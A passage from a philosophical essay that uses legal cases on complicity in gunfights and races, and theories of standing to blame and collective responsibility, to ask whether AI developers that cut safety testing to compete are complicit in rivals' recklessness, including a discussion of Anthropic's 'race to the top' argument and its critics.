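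The defendants argued that opponents in a deadly gun battle cannot share the common purpose that complicity requires. Chief Judge Kaye replied that people can set out to kill each other and still intentionally help each other to have a fight. She found enough evidence that the defendants had tacitly agreed to fight. When Burroughs saw his opponents approach, he told two friends to run, and then he and his opponents kept walking toward each other. An ambush would have been different because it would have surprised one side. Since the men had agreed to fight, each was either the killer or the killer's accomplice, and the prosecutors did not have to prove which.

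This reasoning fits the Model Penal Code's two attitudes, because the men intended the gunfight and recklessly disregarded the danger to anyone nearby. *People v Craft*, a later New York decision, confirms that someone can intend to kill one person while being reckless about another.

Kaye compared the gunfight with *People v. Abbott*, in which two drivers, Abbott and Moon, raced on a residential street until Abbott hit another car and killed three people. Moon hit nobody, but he "made the race possible" by accepting Abbott's challenge.

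A London case raised a similar problem, although it was known who had fired the fatal shot. On 2 October 2007 Armel Gnango, aged 17, took a gun to a car park in New Cross. A man in a red bandana, whom the judges called Bandana Man, opened fire on him, and Gnango fired back. One of Bandana Man's shots killed Magda Pniewska, a 26-year-old care worker who was walking home. A jury convicted Gnango of murder. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the UK Supreme Court restored it by six votes to one.

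All six judges in the majority in *R v Gnango* (2011) relied on an agreement between the gunmen. Lord Phillips and Lord Judge held that the two had agreed to shoot and be shot at, as in a duel, and that each had encouraged the other to shoot by agreeing. Lord Brown and Lord Clarke preferred to call Gnango a principal in the agreed gunfight. Bandana Man had intended to kill or seriously injure Gnango, and English law transferred this intention to the woman he hit by accident. Because Birch does not intend to harm anyone, the case is useful evidence about complicity between opponents but not about complicity in recklessness.

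Lord Kerr, who dissented, doubted that there had been any agreement. Two men who catch sight of each other and start shooting may simply have formed the same intention at the same moment. A gunman also does not encourage return fire merely by accepting the risk of it, since he would much rather hit his opponent first. Kerr's argument is convincing, because the requirement of an agreement excludes very little if a spontaneous exchange of fire is enough to show one.

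Lord Clarke suggested another possible ground, which required no agreement. By firing at Bandana Man, Gnango may have caused him to shoot back, since anyone would have expected that response. Lord Dyson and Lord Kerr had doubts, because English courts generally hold that another person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation. Nobody had put this ground to the jury, so the court did not decide the appeal on it.

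The trial judge had remarked that Gnango might have provoked Bandana Man to fire again but had not encouraged him to. Clarke and Dyson both accepted this distinction, which also applies to Alder and Birch. A release by Alder that makes Birch fear losing customers may provoke Birch into cutting its tests, but provoking the cut does not amount to urging or supporting it.

### What *Jogee* changed

English courts used to apply a broader rule to people who committed a crime together. If two people set out to commit a burglary and one of them killed the householder, the other was guilty of murder if he had foreseen that his companion might kill someone with the intention required for murder. Hughes and Toulson (2016), in *R v Jogee*, held that this rule was wrong. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer that intention.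 The decision did not affect the main ground for Gnango's conviction, because Phillips and Judge had already concluded that the foresight rule did not fit the facts of his case.

Hughes and Toulson also said that complicity does not require an agreement. A person who knows that someone is about to commit a crime, and deliberately assists, is an accomplice. The accomplice need not want the crime to happen. An arms supplier, for example, may intend to help a buyer without caring what the buyer decides to do. Once prosecutors have proved that the accomplice assisted or encouraged the crime, they do not have to prove that the help or encouragement had any effect.

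Alder's foresight might suggest that it intended to encourage Birch if there were no better explanation for the release, but Alder had an obvious commercial reason for it. English juries may also find that people intended a result they did not want, if they knew their acts were virtually certain to cause it. This could show that Alder intended Birch to hurry, but not that Alder encouraged or assisted Birch, which is a separate requirement.

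### Acting in concert in civil law

People who cause harm may have to pay compensation even if they have committed no crime. Section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs, describes three ways in which one person can be liable for harm that another does to a third party:

- **Concerted action:** the person commits a wrongful act together with the other or under a common plan.
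- **Knowing help:** the person knows that the other's conduct is a breach of duty, and gives substantial assistance or encouragement.
- **Help combined with one's own breach:** the person gives substantial assistance towards the harmful result, and their own conduct, considered separately, is also a breach of duty to the victim.

According to the commentary, conduct alone can show an agreement. In one of its examples, a driver tries to overtake another, who speeds up to prevent it. They race side by side for a mile, until one of them hits a third car. Both drivers are liable to the person in that car, although they never spoke to each other.

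Knowing help is close to what Lepora and Goodin call complicity, but the legal test is harder to meet because the help must also be substantial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court drew on the same body of law when victims of terrorism accused social media companies of aiding the Islamic State. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had not consciously taken part in its attack. A developer that publishes a method for anyone to use could make the same defense if a reckless rival adopted it.

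Someone who helps another person cause harm, and whose own conduct breaches a duty, can be liable without having agreed to anything or known that the other person was doing wrong. Alder would not be liable on this basis for releasing a well-tested model, because it would have breached no duty. If Alder publicly cut its own tests to five weeks and Birch copied it, a victim of Birch's model could argue that the cut breached Alder's duty to the public and that Alder's example substantially assisted Birch. The victim would still have to persuade a court that setting an example counts as assistance.

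### Which grounds remain without an agreement

The table shows what the courts relied on in the four modern cases.

| Case | Agreement to race or fight | Encouragement or aid | Defendant's own causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Root* | Root accepted a challenge, but the majority gave it no weight | Not considered | Too indirect, so the court reversed the conviction |
| *McFadden* | Not needed | Not needed | Enough to uphold the convictions |
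| *Russell* | Tacit, inferred from the men's behaviour | Each man aided the others by joining the fight | Not considered separately |
| *Gnango* | All six judges in the majority relied on it | Four of them inferred encouragement from the agreement | Lord Clarke raised it, but the court did not decide |

The reasoning in *Russell* and *Gnango* depends on an agreement, because the courts found the aid or encouragement in the act of joining an agreed fight. Without one, a critic of Alder would have to rely on ordinary encouragement, which requires an intention that Alder seems to lack, or on Alder's own causal role. The causal argument requires no particular attitude towards Birch, but it does not establish complicity. McFadden, for example, was liable for his own reckless driving, and Sulgrove's conduct mattered only because it connected that driving to the deaths.

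The rule about free choices helps explain why the law has a separate category of complicity. On the usual legal view, someone who advises a burglar does not cause the burglary, because the burglar freely chooses to commit it. Courts can still convict the adviser as an accomplice if the adviser meant to help or encourage the burglar. A rival who provokes recklessness without meaning to encourage it may be neither an accomplice nor a legal cause. The reasoning in *McFadden* can make such a rival liable only if the rival was reckless too.

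Courts require these conditions before they punish people. Moral critics can reasonably require less and may, for instance, blame someone who knowingly helps a wrongdoer without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. But the distinction between provoking and encouraging does not depend on the courts' caution about punishment. People also draw it outside the courts, which is why few would call the clean cyclist complicit in his rivals' doping.

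### From the street to the market

AI developers' releases are weaker evidence of a tacit agreement to race than Burroughs's conduct was of a tacit agreement to fight. Kaye inferred the agreement to fight largely from the way Burroughs and his opponents walked towards one another. Burroughs could have run away with his friends, and he had little reason to keep walking except to fight. A critic might see each release as a challenge that the next company accepts by releasing its own model, but a developer has good reason to release a model even if no competitor responds. An agreement would be harder to deny if Alder's chief executive publicly dared Birch to match its five weeks of testing and Birch publicly accepted.

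The activities also differ in their legality. Street races and public gunfights are illegal however skilful the participants are, so anyone who joins in already does wrong. In *Abbott*, the court relied on the race being unlawful as well as dangerous. English manslaughter law has a similar rule. Hughes and Toulson explain that a person who helps with an unlawful act may be guilty if someone dies and any reasonable person would have seen a risk of some harm. Training and selling AI models is generally lawful, so a critic has to show that a particular decision was reckless.

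The *Mackinac* is a better comparison in this respect, because carrying passengers is lawful and useful. Suppose a second steamer had competed for the same passengers. If its captain ran a sound boiler at full speed, and McVay overloaded a corroded one to keep up, we would not call the second captain an accessory to manslaughter. If both boilers were corroded and the captains raced each other, *McFadden* suggests the second captain could be responsible for deaths on the *Mackinac* as well as on his own ship.

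Social benefit is another important difference. A drag race benefits almost nobody, so it is easy to show that its dangers are unjustifiable. An AI model may save lives, for example by helping doctors diagnose diseases earlier. But the model's benefits do not justify every risk its developer takes. Whether a risky decision is justified depends on how much it adds to those benefits.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Birch's model would save 100 lives a week, and that skipping the tests would allow its release seven weeks sooner, saving 700 lives. If skipping them also adds a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives. Skipping them is then unjustified even on a simple count of lives, although the model itself may be well worth having.

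Competition can make the benefit smaller still. If Alder already sells a model that would save most of the same people, the public gains less from having Birch's model early. Similarly, an ambulance may be justified in speeding to a patient, but a second ambulance that races it there adds danger without helping a patient who needs only one.

### Disagreeing about the risk in good faith

If skipping the tests adds a 0.5% chance of an accident instead of 1%, the expected number of deaths falls to 500, and releasing the model early saves more people than it kills. Competent engineers could easily disagree by this much about a new technology. Birch might therefore sincerely deny being reckless, and Alder might sincerely agree.

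Under the New York definition that Kaye applied, people are reckless only if their disregard of the risk is a gross deviation from how a reasonable person would behave. If Birch honestly believes that the added risk is 0.5%, it may be unaware of the facts that make its decision unjustifiable, and may at worst be negligent. If it accepts the figure of 1% but sincerely thinks that beating a competitor is worth 1,000 expected deaths, that belief is no defence, because defendants do not get to decide which risks are justifiable.

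Hughes and Toulson require accomplices to know the facts that make the principal's conduct criminal. They cite a case in which solicitors handled the sale of a house without knowing that the builder had already taken £250 more than the law allowed. An appeal court quashed the solicitors' convictions for aiding the builder's offence. Alder resembles these solicitors if Birch kept the facts about its model and safeguards secret, but not if Alder knew those facts and judged the risk acceptable.

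Alder's complicity also depends on what Birch believes. If Birch is honestly and reasonably mistaken about the risk, Birch is not reckless, so Alder cannot be complicit in recklessness, even if Alder knows the true risk. Alder might then have a duty to warn Birch or the authorities, but neglecting that duty would be Alder's own wrong rather than complicity.

Widespread disagreement among experts makes it harder, but not impossible, to show that a decision was a gross deviation from reasonable conduct, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand, the judge in *Peoni*, held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned the crews. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a necessary precaution.

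Developers also have a financial interest in the answer, since a company that needs a quick release has a motive to find the lower estimate more convincing. Its belief is more credible if it held the same view before a rival put it under pressure, and if it judges competitors by the standard it applies to itself. Birch would find it hard to claim good faith if an independent auditor, such as those the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to engage, had told it that five weeks of testing was too little and it had no good answer. So would Alder if it had read the auditor's report.

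If Alder publicly calls Birch's testing reckless, it does not contribute to Birch's cut in testing, because the warning gives Birch a reason to keep testing. The warning is evidence that Alder knew of the wrong, whereas a company that says nothing can more easily plead ignorance, which may seem to penalise candour. But silence is not a reliable defence against a moral charge, because culpable ignorance is no excuse on Lepora and Goodin's account.

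## Mutual complicity: what the charge adds, who may make it, and when contributing is justified

A developer that skips safety tests is already to blame for the danger from its own model. Also charging it with complicity in a rival's recklessness may seem pointless or even unfair, since critics might be counting the same conduct twice.

### Does the charge count recklessness twice?

If Alder tests its model for twelve weeks and Birch hurries to catch up, Alder is not reckless, so a charge of complicity would not repeat any other charge. But the charge is also weakest here, because releasing a well-tested model, like the clean cyclist's riding, does not contribute to a rival's wrong in the way complicity requires. If Alder tested its own model carefully but rented computing power to Birch, knowing that Birch planned to use it for a model it would release almost untested, the charge would be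 both new and sound, and Alder's own safety record would not be a defense.

Now suppose both companies are careless. Alder publicly cuts its tests to five weeks, and Birch cites this when it does the same. To see what complicity adds, imagine that a third company, Cedar, is already in the market and also tests for five weeks, but keeps this to itself, and no competitor reacts. Alder's and Cedar's models are equally dangerous, so the companies are equally reckless. But Alder also foreseeably helped make Birch's model more dangerous, so the people Birch's model endangers have a complaint against Alder that they do not have against Cedar.

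Critics can still count the same deaths twice when they add up the charges. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alder's cut adds 100 expected deaths through its own model and 20 through its influence on Birch. A critic can call the cut reckless because of all 120, or reckless because of the 100 and complicit because of the 20. Calling it reckless because of all 120 and also complicit because of the 20 counts the 20 twice. Keeping the 20 separate is more informative, because it shows that Birch could have prevented them too.

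The companies' responsibilities can correctly add up to more than the total harm. Birch is fully responsible for the danger from its own model, including the 20 deaths for which Alder is also responsible. Similarly, if two people each fire a fatal shot, both are fully guilty of murder, and a robber is no less guilty because someone lent him a car. Compensation is different because victims should not be paid twice for the same loss, so courts may have to divide the amount owed.

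The charge also affects what Alder should do next. If Alder goes back to twelve weeks of testing, it stops being reckless, but Birch may keep testing for only five and citing Alder's earlier cut. Because Alder helped lower the standard, it has a special reason to say publicly that its cut was a mistake and to press Birch to reverse its own. Cedar, by contrast, could just restore its tests.

If Alder and Birch cut their testing under a joint plan, a charge of complicity adds nothing, because Lepora and Goodin would already hold Alder, as a principal, fully responsible for Birch's cut.

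### Can each company be complicit in the other's wrong?

Alder and Birch can each be complicit in the other's wrong without circularity, because complicity concerns particular decisions. Suppose Alder cuts its testing in March, Birch copies it in June, and Alder cites Birch when it cuts again in September. Alder is complicit in Birch's June decision and Birch in Alder's September one, and no decision has helped to cause itself. If both companies cut their testing at the same moment, neither cut can have influenced the other, although earlier announcements might have influenced both.

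If each company's blame depended on how blameworthy the other was, the reasoning could be circular. Suppose each company's blame score is 100 for its own decision plus the whole of the other's score. Each score would have to be 100 higher than the other, which is impossible. If each company instead added a fifth of the other's score, both would score 125. But part of Alder's score would then be for helping Birch become complicit in Alder's own conduct, for which Alder already answers as a principal.

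Lepora and Goodin's account avoids the problem because it bases an accomplice's blame on how bad the wrong is, not on how blameworthy the principal is. If each company's decision has a badness of 100 and each contributed a fifth to the other's decision, then each company's blame is 100 + 20 = 120, and no further calculation is needed.

One kind of circularity would defeat the charge. Suppose a critic says that Alder's decision is wrong only because it encourages Birch's, and that Birch's is wrong only because it encourages Alder's. The critic has not yet given a reason to think that either is wrong. For the charge to hold, at least one of the decisions has to be wrong for some other reason, such as the danger from the model itself.

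### Cohen on who may condemn

If each company is complicit in the other's wrong, it is doubtful whether either may condemn the other. The philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed this kind of doubt in *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which opens with a remark by Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen asked who is entitled to condemn terrorists, a separate question from whether terrorism is wrong.

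Cohen observed that people can answer criticism by denying that they did the act, or by justifying or excusing it. They can also deny, without disputing the criticism, that this particular critic has standing, which is the philosophers' term for being in a position to make it.

Cohen described two ways to challenge a critic's standing. The first is "look who's talking". Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed an evening at their club, and Goldstein replies that Shapiro missed two the week before. The second is "you're involved in it yourself". A Nazi officer who orders a subordinate to do something terrible, on pain of death, cannot condemn him for obeying, even if the subordinate should have refused, though other people can. Cohen also applied the second reply to critics who asked for the act, left the person no reasonable alternative or supplied the means, for instance by selling weapons.

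If Alder publicly cuts its own tests to five weeks and then calls Birch's testing reckless, Birch can reply both that Alder has done the same thing and that Alder's example helped persuade Birch to do it.

Cohen also suggested that people involved in a wrong can lose the right to condemn it, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. If so, Alder might lose the right to condemn Birch's haste even if Alder was careful, because Alder's release prompted that haste. This is hard to accept, since a clean cyclist can surely condemn rivals who doped to keep up with him.

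Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, offers a better explanation, arguing that involvement removes standing only when it shows that the critic is not committed to the values that condemn the act. He compares two commanders of a Nazi death camp, each of whom orders a guard named Thomas to check the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. Thomas sounds the alarm, and the prisoners die. Steffen, a typical commander, cannot blame Thomas for carrying out an order that he wholeheartedly supported. Jonas secretly opposes the regime and keeps his post to save lives. He had to send someone, and he chose Thomas as the guard most likely to let the prisoners go. Although Jonas is just as involved as Steffen, he can blame Thomas.

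Todd also discusses a case that Matt King devised to show that blameless involvement can remove standing. Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next door to a wonderful ice cream shop, and then scolds him for eating ice cream. Todd thinks that if Charlie has lost the right to scold, it is because his choice of restaurant shows how little he cares about Linus's diet. By the same reasoning, Alder could condemn Birch's haste if Alder had released its own model in the ordinary course of business, but could hardly do so if it had timed the release to panic Birch.

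A developer that joins the race to make it safer will see itself as Jonas. The comparison is flattering, since Jonas spends his time sabotaging the camp, whereas the developer sells the same kind of product as its rivals and profits from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Anthropic would probably still have standing under Todd's test, which requires only that critics endorse the value and have some motivation to act on it. Karpf's point is a better reason to examine the company's accusations closely than to forbid them.

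### Losing the right to blame without being wrong

Suppose Alder says that Birch's short testing creates a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident. The truth of that claim doesn't depend on Alder's own conduct. If a drunk driver shouts that the driver coming the other way is drunk too, pedestrians should still get out of the road. If Alder is also at fault, it may lack the standing to be indignant with Birch or demand an apology, but it can still give evidence about the risk.

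Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that standing matters only because it helps people judge whether blame is accurate and proportionate. On this view, Alder's record is a reason to check its accusation, especially since Alder may gain customers if people believe it. Once an independent auditor has confirmed that Birch's testing is inadequate, there is little reason to ask whether Alder is entitled to complain. Yaure's view seems right for the public, who mainly need to know how dangerous Birch's model is. But it explains less well why Birch might reasonably resent Alder's blame even when the accusation is true.

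Keeping compromised critics quiet also has a downside. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, notes that hypocritical blame seems wrong and yet seems better than silence. The second point is especially strong in AI, where few outsiders can judge whether a company's tests are adequate. If every developer with a poor record said nothing about its rivals, the public would lose some of its best-informed critics.

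Ray (2025), in *In Their Name*, argues that hypocrisy and complicity do not by themselves remove a person's standing to hold someone else accountable on behalf of a third party. Ray is writing about states that punish offenders in their people's name. If he is right, a government that had encouraged the AI race could still hold Birch accountable on the public's behalf. Alder probably could not, since nobody appointed it to speak for the public.

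Critics can also regain standing. Yaure states the usual condition: complicity makes blame inappropriate only if the critic has not made adequate efforts to put it right. Todd gives the example of Paul, who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world and at 45 is a devoted husband and father. Todd argues that Paul may blame a young man who abandons his family in the same way, but should not pretend to find the temptation incomprehensible.

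Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, criticises the industry in much this way. In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio 2026), an open letter to the companies' staff, he writes that his own work helped create the present danger and that he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue it. He says he is not judging those who stay, but he asks them to consider whether they want to be part of what the companies are doing.

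So Alder and Birch may both lose the right to blame each other, even if each is right about the other. Customers, governments and the people at risk can still condemn both companies.

### The "race to the top"

A company might instead admit that it contributes to its rivals' wrongs and argue that contributing was its best option. Lepora and Goodin leave room for this argument because they treat complicity as a pro tanto wrong. *Lepora and Goodin (2013) On Complicity and Compromise (1)* (Soyo_Kim, 2025) quotes a passage in which they say that whether complicity was right on balance depends on how bad the alternatives would have been.

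Among the leading developers, Anthropic has the most developed argument of this kind. Amodei presents the "race to the top" as a reason for the company to exist rather than as a reply to a charge of complicity, but it can serve as one. In its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. The risk from AI depends on how developers build it, and careful development can make the risk very small.
2. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so one careful company's withdrawal would not stop it and might help authoritarian states to take the lead.
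3. A careful company that succeeds commercially can make its competitors more careful.
4. This influence reduces the overall risk by more than the company's own progress increases it.
5. A careful company should therefore compete at the frontier.

In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says a careful company can share safety techniques, compete for staff through responsible practices, and publish analyses of risk that improve public oversight. He adds that carefully built AI may be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

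Amodei denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics doubt that careful development can make the risk small. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

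Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that researchers could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, went further, telling Mills (2026) for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that he does not believe developers can scale AI safely, and that the people involved in scaling it "are doing something wrong".

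Amodei can reply that he wants to slow down because there is no plan today, and that the lack of one does not show that safe AI is impossible. But the defence requires developers to find a solution before they build something they cannot control. The promise to stop is also hard to rely on while the company that would lose most by stopping decides whether the evidence is strong enough to stop.

Bengio argues mainly against the idea that a responsible company must win the race. He writes that each American developer claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, but that none of them is prepared to build it safely. If he is right, it matters much less which of them wins. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful.

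This objection is stronger against the reasoning Coxon attributes to Anthropic's staff than against Amodei's official argument, which depends on influencing competitors rather than beating them. But the official argument therefore gives less reason to be in front. Mowshowitz points out that a company can run a race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, although he thinks the strategy is less powerful from there.

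Bengio also says no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, this would not help a careful company decide whether to withdraw, because there may be some risk either way. More usefully, he argues that people can work on safety without selling frontier models. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. A defender of Anthropic could answer that a non-profit does not put pressure on other developers by winning their customers. Bengio grants that employees of the leading companies have information and resources that outsiders lack.

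Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that the "top" towards which Anthropic draws its competitors is still far too low. If so, the competitors speed up without becoming safe enough to make up for it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, gives some support to this view in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

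Amodei replies that example alone is not enough, so he asks for laws that would bind everyone. He also notes that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, the White House Accord called for similar steps across the industry. This is consistent with a race to the top, but the attack on Hugging Face had given the government and the other companies their own reasons to act.

Karpf questions whether the practice is worth copying. He expects embedded evaluators to become either poorly paid juniors or future employees of the companies they inspect, unless a government backs them. He also complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. This justifies suspicion, but a rule can benefit both its author and the public. The worry about evaluators is more serious, because competitors who copy a weak safeguard do not become much safer.

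### When the justification would succeed

Amodei compares the world with Anthropic to a world without it. Lepora and Goodin ask a more demanding question, because theirs covers every option the company has. The table shows why this matters, using invented estimates of the chance that AI causes a disaster. In this example, the chance would be 20% if Alder left the industry.

| What Alder does | Added by speeding up rivals | Removed by making rivals safer | Chance of disaster |
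|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the industry | 0 points | 0 points | 20% |
| Competes from second place | 1 point | 4 points | 17% |
| Leads | 4 points | 6 points | 18% |

With these figures, Alder could truthfully say that the world is safer with it in the lead than without it. Leading would still be the wrong choice, because Alder would do more good from second place. If leading removed 8 points instead of 6, the chance of disaster would fall to 16% and leading would be best. The table leaves out the benefits of AI, which might favour going faster.

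Nobody can measure these effects to within a point or two, and the people making the estimates often own shares in the company. Alder's managers should therefore ask what they would think of the same estimates if Birch offered them.

Even a sound case for competing at the frontier does not justify everything a company does there. Schindler had to keep his factory running to protect his workers, but that would not have justified supplying the German army with more than he needed to. Similarly, if Alder could keep its influence while releasing its model a month later, the case for being at the frontier does not justify releasing it now. On Gardner's view, if Alder releases a model purely to win customers, a public benefit that played no part in the decision does not help justify the release.

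If the justification succeeds, it also clears Alder of recklessness, because a justified risk is not reckless. But it does not clear Birch, just as Schindler's good reasons for contributing to the German war effort did not make the war any less wrong.

### What the company would still owe

A justified act can still create a duty to compensate the people it harms. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore through. The waves drove the ship against the dock, damaging the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

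Amodei favours a narrower rule for AI. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says companies should be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". Under this rule, a company that could justify its risks might owe the victims nothing. *Vincent* suggests that it should owe them something, at least when it knowingly put other people at risk to protect its own position. The case for payment is weaker if Birch's model caused the harm, since Birch chose to release it and should pay first.

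Money is a poor remedy for a disaster that kills many people, and useless if it kills everyone, so a company has to provide most of what it owes beforehand. Lepora and Goodin say that a complicit person has a case to answer. Here, the answer is owed to the people at risk, who never agreed to bear that risk. Alder should tell them how large it thinks the danger is and why it believes its influence on rivals outweighs the speed it adds to AI development. It should also support rules that would let someone else check and overrule that judgement.

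Alder owes more specific help with the danger it contributed to. If Alder's example led Birch to test for five weeks, Alder could offer Birch its testing tools for free or lend it staff to run the missing tests. Alder would lose part of its lead, and its willingness to accept that loss would be good evidence that it had joined the race for the reason it gave.

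## Shared responsibility without complicity

Complicity requires a principal, and the total danger that Alder, Birch and Cedar create together has none. If each company's decisions were tolerable on their own, there would be no wrong for anyone to be complicit in. Kutz responded to this problem by extending his account to cover unstructured harms. Other philosophers explain how people can be responsible in such cases without relying on an accomplice's relation to a principal.

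### May on risky attitudes and conduct

Larry May argues in *Sharing Responsibility* (1992) that people share responsibility for a harm when their attitudes or conduct made it more likely, even if someone else carried it out. His main example is racist violence. Someone who holds racist attitudes but never attacks anyone helps create a climate in which attacks are more likely, and May thinks this person bears part of the responsibility when one happens. Each person's share depends on the part they played. For people whose part was slight, May thinks shame can be more fitting than guilt.

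This responsibility is mostly for harm that has occurred or risks that people have already taken. It also gives them a reason to change, since May thinks people can choose to give up their attitudes.

A company's attitudes are its policies and working culture. If Alder's managers treat safety tests as a nuisance and say so in public, they make it easier for managers elsewhere to do the same. Alder would then share responsibility for an accident with Birch's model, even if nobody could connect Alder to a particular decision. Cedar would share responsibility only for risks that grew after it entered the market.

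May's account works best when the attitude is already objectionable, as racism is. If raising a risk were enough, Alder would share responsibility for Birch's haste even after releasing a carefully tested model, and the clean cyclist would share responsibility for his rivals' doping. May's view is more plausible if it covers only faulty attitudes and conduct, but then it barely applies to a race among companies that each behave acceptably.

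### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young designed her theory for that kind of case. *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She faces homelessness because she cannot find another flat she can afford within reach of her job. The people she deals with treat her decently and obey the law. Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice because it results from many people pursuing their own aims within accepted rules.

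Young distinguishes two ways of assigning responsibility. On the liability model, we look for the people whose faulty conduct caused a harm, so that we can punish them or make them pay compensation. On her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply blame. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, the privileges they get from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to act with others.

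Young kept the liability model for ordinary wrongs, so she could blame Birch for a reckless cut in testing. The social connection model would apply to the conditions that make careful testing expensive, such as customers who switch to whichever model is newest and investors who punish delay. Customers and investors would share responsibility for changing these conditions, but the three developers would have to do much more, because they have the most power over the pace of development, profit from it and are few enough to act together.

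Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to Young's book that a responsibility of this kind cannot stay free of blame forever. If Alder had a duty last year to work for better rules and did nothing, Alder is at fault this year. Under Young's model, it would start each time without blame for past failures. Nussbaum is right, and her point matters more for companies than for most people, because companies keep records of what they lobbied for and against.

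### Williams on the missing institutions

In *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms*, Williams (2018) finds many accomplices to climate change but no clear principals, and still calls their involvement "complicity". He holds that an accomplice gives a criminal moral support, whether or not the help has any effect, and that people who take part in a harmful way of life support it in the same way, however much they regret the harm.

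Williams builds on several recent readings of Immanuel Kant, who held that we must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Tamar Schapiro replies that honesty is meant to let people deal with one another in good faith. The murderer's intent keeps honesty from serving that purpose, so an honest answer would be complicity. A developer could face a similar problem if it usually publishes its safety techniques but learns that a competitor will use the next one only to justify skipping tests. On Schapiro's view, it should look for a substitute that serves the original purpose, such as sharing the technique only with companies that keep testing.

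Sometimes people cannot act rightly on their own. Christine Korsgaard describes Kant's state of nature, in which no public authority settles disputes about rights. Two people who each defend themselves on their own judgement may end up using force against each other, and neither can act rightly. Kant concluded that people have a duty to leave this condition by creating a public authority, although no individual can do so alone. Lucy Allais finds a similar problem in unjust states. A rich person who gives money to a beggar still cannot give him what he is owed, which is a livelihood that does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

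A careful Alder may be in such a trap. If it races, it adds to the danger, and if it stops, it may leave AI development to careless companies. No authority decides how fast companies may move. On this view, Alder's main duty is the forward-looking one of helping to create such an authority.

Williams also thinks that guilt, blame and compensation suit these cases badly, because ordinary people cannot opt out of an economy that runs on fossil fuels. This reasoning does not apply to AI developers, since nobody has to train frontier models. Cedar chose to enter the market when it could see what the race was like. Williams allows for this difference. He says his account supports sharper accusations against some people and more pressure on those with greater power. His examples of culpability range from everyday consumers to those determined to extract the last fossil fuels, and the developers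 are much closer to the extractors.

### Held on failing to organise

Even if no company can create an authority alone, we may still be able to blame several for not creating one together. Virginia Held defended this kind of blame in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her examples, a passenger on an underground train attacks and strangles another while several strangers, who could easily overpower him together, look on. Held thinks we can hold the strangers responsible as a collection, because any reasonable person would see what the group had to do and that it would probably work.

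In another example, three pedestrians who do not know one another find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding badly. They can free him only by working together, but they disagree about how to do it, and he dies. Held blames them for failing to form a group that could choose a method, but not for failing to use the best method, because it was not obvious which one that was.

Held's judgement is about a failure that has already happened. It would apply to Alder, Birch and Cedar if they could see that someone had to decide how fast it was safe to go, and could have set up a way of deciding but did not. Each company would be answerable for this failure even if it was never complicit in another's decision.

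Held's wording invites the objection that a collection of strangers is not an agent, so it cannot have a duty to do anything. Stephanie Collins takes this objection seriously in *Group Duties* (2019), where she distinguishes three kinds of group:

- **Combinations** have neither a common goal nor a common way of making decisions. They have no duties as groups. Each member should do the best it can in view of what it expects the others to do, which Collins calls I-reasoning.
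- **Coalitions** share a goal but have no common way of making decisions. They have no duties as groups either, but their members should we-reason. This means working out which pattern of actions is best for the group and doing one's own part on the presumption that the others will do theirs.
- **Collectives**, such as companies and states, can make decisions as groups and can therefore have duties of their own.

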